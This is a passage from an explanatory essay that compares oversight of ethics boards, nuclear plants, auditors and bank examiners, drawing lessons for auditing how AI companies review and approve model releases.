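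Federal rules also require the board's minutes to show who attended, what the board decided, how many members voted each way, and why the board rejected a study or required changes. The minutes must summarise the discussion of disputed issues and how the board resolved them, but they don't have to attribute arguments to individual members. The board must keep its records for at least three years after the research ends, and federal inspectors can read and copy them.

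Two agencies within the Department of Health and Human Services do most of the inspecting. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers studies of the products it regulates, and the Office for Human Research Protections covers research that the department funds. If a board breaks the rules, the FDA can stop it from approving new studies or block new participants from joining existing ones. If an institution refuses an inspection, the FDA can also disregard the study's data, and a drug company could lose its approval as a result.

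#### Few inspections

Federal inspectors rarely visit institutional review boards. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted about 2,300 boards in the United States. The Office for Human Research Protections aimed to carry out only three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA averaged 133 a year from 2010 to 2021, according to *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* (2023). If the two agencies spread their inspections evenly, each board would be inspected about once every 17 years. In practice, some boards are inspected more often than others, and the FDA doesn't oversee them all.

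GAO also found that the agencies had not examined how effective the boards were, and the department agreed to look for ways to measure this. The ethics-board system is decades old, so its inspectors have had time to study whether boards that keep good minutes oversee safer research. A later GAO report found that the FDA's inspections of clinical research had declined and that its inspection workforce was shrinking.

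When the agencies do act, the effects can be large. In 2001 a healthy volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The Office for Human Research Protections investigated and found that the university's boards did not individually discuss most new studies at their meetings. The office suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, but let much of it resume within days. The boards' records helped show what had gone wrong, but nobody had acted on them before the death.

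#### The fictitious gel

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office covertly tested three review boards. Its investigators invented a medical device company and asked the boards to approve a human trial of its product, a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after an operation. Two boards rejected the study as too risky. The third, a commercial company in Colorado called Coast IRB, approved it unanimously without checking the investigators' false claim that the FDA had already cleared the gel. Coast complained that the government had deceived it. The FDA sent Coast a warning letter, and the company stopped approving new studies and soon closed.

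Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate. Coast's complaint also had some merit, because review boards rely on honest applicants and aren't designed to catch forgeries. Still, the other two boards faced the same deception and rejected the study. An inspector who read Coast's minutes would have seen a proper meeting with a quorum and a recorded vote.

Coast also charged fees for its reviews, so it had a commercial reason to please applicants. Jonathan Green, a doctor quoted in *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?*, sees the boards' incentives as a larger problem than the shortage of inspections. Most boards belong to universities, but GAO reported growing use of independent ones. An AI company's board can't lose a client to a rival board, but its members may depend on the company for their salaries and shares, and that probably gives them a stronger incentive to approve.

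#### Test submissions at an AI company

An auditor could test an AI review board in much the same way. With permission from the board of directors, the auditor would take a real proposal, such as one to loosen a medical filter, and alter it so that a competent reviewer should object. The altered version might include only English test results for a product with many Spanish-speaking users. If the review board asked for the missing results, the control worked on that occasion. If it approved the launch, the auditor would reveal the test before anything reached users.

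Such tests would measure whether reviewers notice a problem that nobody has pointed out, which no file can show. They also wouldn't need an agreed threshold for acceptable risk, because the auditor can choose a flaw that nearly everyone would recognise. But reviewers may resent the deception and start to distrust honest colleagues. Companies already send their staff fake phishing emails for a similar purpose, so an occasional test seems acceptable if reviewers are told in general terms to expect it.

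Ethics boards also let one experienced member approve a small change to a study without a meeting. Only the full board can reject such a change, and the board must keep all its members informed of these approvals. An AI company could adopt the same rule for exemptions, so that the whole review board would learn of every exemption granted.

The scarcity of inspectors should matter less in AI. If American agencies put the effort they spend on 2,300 ethics boards into five leading AI companies, they could inspect each company more than 20 times a year. The FDA's sanctions would be much harder to copy. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if it doesn't trust the research, but no American agency has to approve an AI model before it goes on sale.

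### Britain's nuclear safety committees

Britain's nuclear industry has the closest equivalent to an AI review board whose records go straight to a regulator. Companies need a licence to operate a nuclear site, and condition 13 of the standard licence requires them to set up a nuclear safety committee. Much like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the committee advises on safety proposals but doesn't make the final decision.

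The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has far more control over the committee's design than any outsider has over the design of a review board at an AI company. It approves the terms of reference and can object to individual members. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the company's operations. At least five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting. The committee can give advice only at a properly constituted meeting, except under emergency arrangements that the ONR has approved, so an executive can't settle a difficult question by privately consulting a few sympathetic members.

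The company must send the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) a full and accurate record of each committee meeting within 14 days. The ONR can also demand the documents the committee considered. If the company intends to reject any of the committee's advice, it must tell the ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

The last duty would be especially valuable at an AI company. Under a version of condition 13, OpenAI would have to report each rejection of the Safety Advisory Group's advice, ideally before the launch. The report could be a page long and wouldn't need to reveal how the model works. If there were no regulator to receive it, OpenAI could send it to its outside auditor and the directors' safety committee.

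Nuclear sites also make too many changes for a committee to discuss them all. British licensees must classify modifications by their importance to safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require them to get its agreement before making the most important ones. An AI company could classify its changes in the same way, so that the full review board considers new models and major changes to safeguards, and trained staff approve the rest. An auditor would then have to check the classifications, because a team in a hurry has a reason to call a change minor.

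There is little public evidence on how often these committees have changed a company's decision, and they don't prevent all serious failures. In April 2005, staff at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield discovered that about 83,000 litres of highly radioactive liquid had leaked from a broken pipe. The liquid stayed inside a sealed concrete cell and injured nobody, but the pipe had been leaking for months while staff missed the signs. A committee that reviews proposals can't catch a fault that nobody has brought to it. The monitoring conditions in an AI launch approval have the same weakness, because they only work if someone reads the alerts.

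### America's resident inspectors

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each operating site. They walk through the control room, attend the plant's daily meetings, read its internal problem reports and watch repairs and tests. They can therefore hear managers discuss whether to keep a reactor running while a safety system is out of order. A visitor six months later would have to reconstruct that discussion from records.

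Federal rules give Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors the same immediate, unfettered access to a nuclear plant that its regular employees have. The company running the plant must give them office space and may not warn staff when they arrive. AI companies have promised evaluators similar access, but unlike nuclear plants, they can end the arrangement. The NRC also pays its inspectors and limits how long they can stay at one plant.

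Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that nobody can tell whether a nuclear plant, drug or AI system is safe from the finished product alone, so outsiders have to oversee how people design it. They also note that nuclear regulators oversee both individual safeguards and safety culture, meaning how seriously an organisation's people take safety in their daily work. A resident inspector can watch this directly, for instance by seeing how a manager responds when an engineer asks for a delay.

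#### A success and a failure

Nobody has tested resident inspectors the way Duflo and colleagues tested pollution auditors in Gujarat. Every operating American nuclear plant has resident inspectors, so there is no comparison group, and the evidence comes from individual cases.

NRC inspectors found the flood protection plan at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska inadequate. It relied partly on stacking sandbags on floodgates too narrow to hold them. The company disputed the finding, but the NRC upheld it in 2010 and the company strengthened its defences. In June 2011 the Missouri River surrounded the plant, and the buildings most important to safety stayed dry. The water stayed below the highest level the plant had to prepare for, so the old plan might have been enough, but inspectors had still persuaded a reluctant company to fix a real weakness before the flood. This is better evidence for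 inspection backed by legal power than for having inspectors live nearby.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is the best-known failure. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout the years the hole was forming.

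The NRC also missed a chance to find the damage sooner. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year and check for the kind of cracks found at similar reactors. The company wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and the NRC settled on mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced this decision. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. Inspectors with excellent access and strong legal powers can still miss evident problems, and their superiors can hesitate to use those powers when a shutdown is expensive.

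#### Inspectors without a rulebook

Resident inspectors would be easy to place at AI companies, since there are only a few leading developers and METR already has a team at Anthropic. However, they would lack the detailed limits that nuclear inspectors work from. A nuclear plant's licence specifies, for example, how long the reactor can run with a backup generator out of service before the operators must shut it down, so an inspector can detect a violation just by tracking the time.

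An evaluator at an AI company who hears managers approve a doubtful launch has no such limit to cite unless the company has written one. A simple rule could require the company to repair a failed system for detecting dangerous conversations within 24 hours or restrict the model it monitors. Checking compliance would not require deciding how dangerous the model is. The 24-hour limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but a deadline that everyone knows in advance is easier to enforce than a promise to act promptly.

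AI companies also make decisions faster than nuclear plants do. An evaluator can't sit in on the review meetings for hundreds of small launches a year, and would have to choose which to attend and check a sample of the rest using records.

### How each system would handle a skipped review

In the opening example, an executive let a team skip the review of a second model with a looser filter, even though the review board's head had objected in writing. The table shows what outsiders would learn if an AI company followed each system's rules.

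| System | What outsiders would receive or see | Would they discover the skipped review? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's privacy order | A list of review decisions every quarter | Not from the list, but the exemption would break the order, and an assessor who compared the list with actual launches would find it |
| Medical ethics boards | Minutes, if an inspector came | Probably not, because the board never discussed the second model |
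| British nuclear committees | A record of each meeting within 14 days, and notice of any rejected advice | Only if the committee had met and advised against the launch; one member's written objection isn't formal advice |
| American resident inspectors | Daily meetings, internal reports and conversations with staff | Quite possibly, if the inspector read the objection or heard about the launch |

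Britain's rule could cover this case if it required the company to notify the outsider of every exemption from review, as well as every rejection of the committee's advice. An executive could still break the rule by staying silent, but would then be hiding a decision from an inspector and could no longer call it an ordinary exemption.

Nuclear regulators can also keep a reactor shut, which costs the plant's owner a great deal of money each day. An AI company that ignored the same finding would mostly risk bad publicity. It could give the finding more force by agreeing in advance to take an unreviewed model offline until the board has reviewed it. This would work only if someone other than the executive who granted the exemption could enforce the agreement.

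## Financial auditing and bank supervision

Government inspectors oversee nuclear plants and ethics boards, but listed companies answer mainly to private accounting firms, which they choose and pay. Banks must also admit government examiners. Brundage and colleagues want private firms to audit AI companies under an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, prefers bank-style supervision, in which officials have wide powers to gather information and considerable freedom in using them.

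### How a statutory audit works

A statutory audit is a legally required audit of a company's accounts. Investors and lenders use it to decide whether they can trust the accounts.

The auditor checks the accounts against detailed accounting rules, such as those on when a company may count a sale as revenue, and needs evidence to do so. British law gives auditors the right to see a company's books at any time and to question its staff, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads an auditor commits a crime. An American company can refuse to hand over a document, but the auditor can then decline to give an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, generally won't accept accounts without an auditor's opinion, so a serious refusal could lead to the company's removal from the stock exchange.

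Auditors also read the minutes of the board of directors and its committees, looking for anything the accounts may have left out, such as a lawsuit or a loan to a director. American auditors get managers to confirm in writing that they have handed over all the minutes.

An auditor has to find only the material mistakes, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Many auditors start with a threshold of about 5% of annual pre-tax profit. SEC staff warn them not to rely on a percentage alone, because a much smaller error matters if it turns a loss into a profit or hides an illegal payment.

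At the end of an audit, the auditor signs a public opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. Investors or the client may sue an auditor who signs carelessly, and a regulator may impose penalties. Every year, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years.

### Enron and Wirecard

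This system has failed even when the auditor had every right it needed. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of those accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting.

Carl Bass, an internal reviewer and accounting expert at Andersen, objected to how its client Enron accounted for some of its deals. The partners who served Enron overrode his advice, and in early 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen stopped him from working on Enron matters. That autumn Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that Enron had a risk committee and Andersen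 had quality controls. Auditors of an AI company's review board should therefore find out what happened to the people who objected, as well as whether the company recorded their objections.

EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, made a more basic mistake. Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts managed by a trustee. Auditors normally confirm a balance by writing directly to the bank. According to the Financial Times, EY went three years without doing so at a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Wirecard later claimed that the money was in two Philippine banks. In June 2020 both banks said they had no such accounts, and Wirecard collapsed within days. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, but in 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined it €500,000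 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

An AI auditor can avoid EY's mistake with little effort. If a decision file contains a report from an outside laboratory, the auditor should get a copy directly from the laboratory, not from the product team that wanted the launch.

### Section 404 and the audit of controls

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from doing most consulting for the companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under section 404, a listed company's managers must assess each year whether its internal controls would prevent or catch a material error in the accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

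The audit of internal controls is the part of financial auditing closest to auditing a release process, because the auditor examines how the company reaches its figures as well as the figures themselves. The auditor starts with the parts of the accounts where an error would do the most damage and works out how one could happen. The auditor then identifies the controls that should stop it, such as a second signature on large contracts, and tests whether they work. If there is a reasonable possibility that a material error could get past them, the company has a "material weakness", and the auditor must conclude that its controls are ineffective, even if the accounts are correct.

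By the same rule, an AI auditor could report a material weakness if product managers can exempt their own launches from review and nobody checks the exemptions. One such weakness would be enough for an adverse opinion, so the company couldn't offset it with other controls that work well.

Section 404 also avoids the problem with PwC's assessments of Facebook, which covered only the controls that Facebook's managers had described. An auditor under section 404 must also look for missing controls. This is difficult. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors found serious deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed. In two of these, Deloitte had failed to identify and test any control over an important risk. At one consumer-goods company, for instance, it tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in some business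 units.

An AI company shouldn't copy section 404's timing for product launches. The auditor's opinion applies to the last day of the financial year, so a company can repair a control in November and get a clean opinion for December 31. That is reasonable for accounts, which the company can correct before publishing them. But by the time an AI company repairs a control, users may already have spent months with a product that the broken control let through.

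Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already go through a section 404 audit every year. It covers controls over their accounts and does not examine how they decide to release AI models.

### Do control audits and inspections work?

Small companies don't need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, and this exemption has allowed researchers to estimate what the opinion is worth. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay calculated in 2017 that exempt companies had saved about $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They also estimated that these companies lost $719 million in later earnings because they didn't fix weak controls, and that their share prices were slow to reflect $935 million of bad news that audits of the controls would have revealed. The fee savings are the most reliable of these figures, because the other two depend on a statistical model that predicts which companies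 had undisclosed weaknesses.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, also in 2017, studied whether auditors improve after the PCAOB criticises their work on controls. They compared changes over time at audit firms that received more criticism with changes at firms that received less. Firms where inspectors found more deficiencies later gave more adverse opinions on their clients' controls, including to clients whose accounts did contain errors. They also charged higher fees, presumably because they did more work. This is good evidence that somebody should inspect the auditors, although accounting firms may respond more strongly than AI evaluators would, because they can lose clients after a bad inspection.

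#### The sudden improvement of 2025

The PCAOB's latest results seem to show that inspection improves audits. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
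| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| All Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but not the company's books, so they often can't tell. The percentages also don't apply to all of a firm's work, because inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits for their risks and only 12 at random. None of the 12 had a serious deficiency, but if 22% of all Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would still contain no deficient audits about 5% of the time.

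George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in a year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the fall from 20% to 8% had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being luck. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been 17%. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but Kramer notes that the PCAOB published a study of the smaller improvement in 2024 and nothing comparable for 2025. He also notes that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

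Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the PCAOB's board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings from the draft reports. His main clue is that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. He admits this is speculation, and the law keeps the drafts secret. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out an innocent change in which audits the inspectors picked. The PCAOB warns that its results may not be comparable from year to year.

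Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary actions also fell in 2025, from 51 to 37, and that its penalties halved to about $17.6 million. Better audits, a weaker regulator or both could explain the drop.

The uncertainty matters for Brundage and colleagues' proposal of a non-profit auditor of auditors, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would have government-approved standards. A government that wanted lenient AI audits could pressure this body, as Kramer fears has happened at the PCAOB. There would be few AI audits, however, so the body could inspect them all and publish what it found in each. Readers could then judge its strictness from the details instead of a percentage.

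### How bank examiners work

Bank examiners are public officials, and banks cannot choose or dismiss them. Federal law lets examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath.

Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains why governments supervise banks. An investor can't tell from a bank's accounts how carefully it made its loans, and a bank can move money into a riskier business very quickly. Regulators can't directly measure a bank's chance of failing, so they rely on substitutes such as minimum requirements for capital (the shareholders' money available to absorb losses). A bank can meet these requirements while becoming more dangerous. For example, early international rules required no capital for loan commitments of up to a year, so banks made many that lasted just under a year.

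A bank examination can take a team of up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). The largest banks are supervised continuously. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest banking groups. Such teams spend most of their time reading the bank's regular internal reports, some of them daily. They also meet its managers and ask them questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Unlike nuclear resident inspectors, they don't all work on site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps staff at some banks permanently, but British regulators generally don't.

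Examination seems to make banks more careful. Tarullo cites a study by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche of a natural experiment. In 1983, a regulator moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the staff didn't move with it, and the region had fewer examinations. Savings institutions there then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere.

#### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners supervised Silicon Valley Bank throughout the years before it failed in March 2023. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years. 94% of its deposits were uninsured, about twice the industry average, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had also put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose.

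The examiners knew about some of these weaknesses and were slow to act. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a requirement to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals. The examiners seem to have accepted management's argument that the shortfall was only "operational", and took no action. When the bank's models gave unfavourable results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and the examiners were again slow to respond. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

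According to Tarullo, the examiners focused almost entirely on the bank's process for managing its cash and paid too little attention to how much it had. An auditor of release decisions could easily make the same mistake. The auditor might confirm that the review board received every form on time but miss an alarming test result by not reading the attachments.

Six official reports examined the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks in spring 2023. On many issues, outsiders still can't tell whether an examiner raised the right concern and a superior overruled it, so supervisors evidently need to keep decision files too.

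Tarullo cautions against judging supervision by its failures, because decisions that seemed reasonable at the time look foolish once a bank has failed, and the public doesn't hear about the banks that examiners saved. He thinks the broader research suggests that supervision has made banks safer overall, but expects serious lapses to recur whoever runs the agencies.

### What secrecy gains and costs

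American regulators treat examination reports, ratings and related letters as confidential supervisory information, which a bank generally can't disclose without permission. In 2026 the OCC and FDIC proposed to let banks share this information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without seeking permission each time, according to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026). The proposals wouldn't give the public a general right to see what examiners found.

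Secrecy encourages bank managers to admit problems to examiners, since the problems won't become public. It also prevents panic. If a regulator announced that a bank was badly run, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and destroy a bank that could have recovered.

The fear of panic is a weak reason for secrecy at an AI company. If customers stop using a chatbot because its safety review was poor, the company loses sales, but the chatbot doesn't become more dangerous. The argument about candour applies more fully, and so does the concern that a detailed report would help attackers.

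According to Tarullo, the main drawback of secrecy is lopsided accountability. A bank knows when examiners are too strict and can complain to their superiors or to Congress, but the public usually finds out that examiners were too lenient only after a bank has failed. Secrecy also lets a regulator's leaders relax supervision without changing any published rule.

Even a public change to supervision can be hard to evaluate. In May 2026, Reuters called the Trump administration's changes to bank supervision the biggest overhaul since the 2008 financial crisis (Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026)). Regulators say examiners had become too preoccupied with processes, and Silicon Valley Bank's failure gives that complaint some support. But one of the changes lets the Federal Reserve rate a large bank "well managed" even if its governance and controls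 are "deficient". Outsiders can't tell from the new rule which weaknesses examiners now ignore.

When PCAOB inspectors criticise an audit firm's quality control system, the criticism stays private for 12 months and becomes public only if the firm hasn't dealt with it satisfactorily by then. This compromise lets the firm discuss its problems frankly and gives it a strong reason to fix them. An AI auditor could handle weaknesses in a review process the same way, perhaps with a two-month limit because products change quickly. This would be wrong for a fault already endangering users, and the public would never learn about problems the company fixed on time unless the auditor published at least a short summary.

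Banking rules also require disclosure after some failures. If a failure costs the deposit insurance fund enough money, the regulator's inspector general must investigate and report on how the regulator supervised the bank. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve went further and released many of the original documents. A law on AI audits could require similar disclosure after a serious incident, when the public would most need to know what the auditor had found.

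### How much of this applies to AI

The obvious objection to these comparisons is that a financial auditor checks figures against rules, while a review board has to judge an uncertain danger. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, describe a related problem with banks that use AI. Banks' older scorecards for borrowers used a short, fixed list of factors, and a supervisor could trace each one to a document and a reason. AI models change continually, so a supervisor who approves one version may know little about the next, and banks often rent the models from other companies.

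The LessWrong essay concedes that finance has widely accepted measures of risk and AI does not, but argues that this makes supervision more suitable, because officials can ask new questions without waiting for agreed rules. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank lends this some support. The bank's official capital ratios were well above the minimum, so an examiner relying on them would have found nothing wrong. Asking what would happen if interest rates rose and depositors left might have revealed the danger.

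But an official can be free to use judgement and still have no standard for deciding. Tarullo complains that Congress has never specified how safe banks should be, which makes it easy to blame supervisors after any failure and hard to establish what they should have done. An official supervising an AI company would have even less guidance. Wills, as quoted in the LessWrong essay, would let supervisors prohibit, delay or undo a model's release. A company could fairly object to losing a launch because one official felt uneasy.

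Auditors can test factual matters, such as whether staff can bypass a release control, without settling this argument. They can sign an opinion on the results, and another body can inspect their files. Auditors could also apply the concept of materiality if they defined it by the kind of failure instead of a percentage. For example, they could treat any concealed override as material, just as financial auditors can treat a small illegal payment.

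AI auditing does not yet have an equivalent of the clean opinion, in which a financial auditor states that a company's accounts as a whole are fair. Financial auditors can give that opinion because accountants broadly agree on what fairness requires. Without similar agreement on what makes a model "acceptably safe", an auditor who declared one so would be presenting a personal judgement as a professional finding. AI auditors may also face weaker legal liability. An investor can argue that they bought shares because they trusted the audited accounts, but someone harmed by a chatbot has probably never heard of its auditor.

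Bank supervision offers a partial answer to the lack of agreed standards. In a "horizontal" examination, officials study the same practice at several banks at once. An AI supervisor could ask five companies for the decision file on their latest major model and compare what evidence each review board demanded. If four boards insisted on testing the final version and the fifth approved a launch based on tests of an earlier version, the fifth would have to explain why. METR's questionnaire for four AI companies was a modest step in this direction, though it didn't cover release decisions.

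Comparing companies can't reveal a mistake they all share. Before the 2008 crisis, banks held large amounts of highly rated mortgage securities that later lost much of their value. An examiner who compared one bank with another might have found nothing unusual, and the capital rules treated many of those securities as very low risk.
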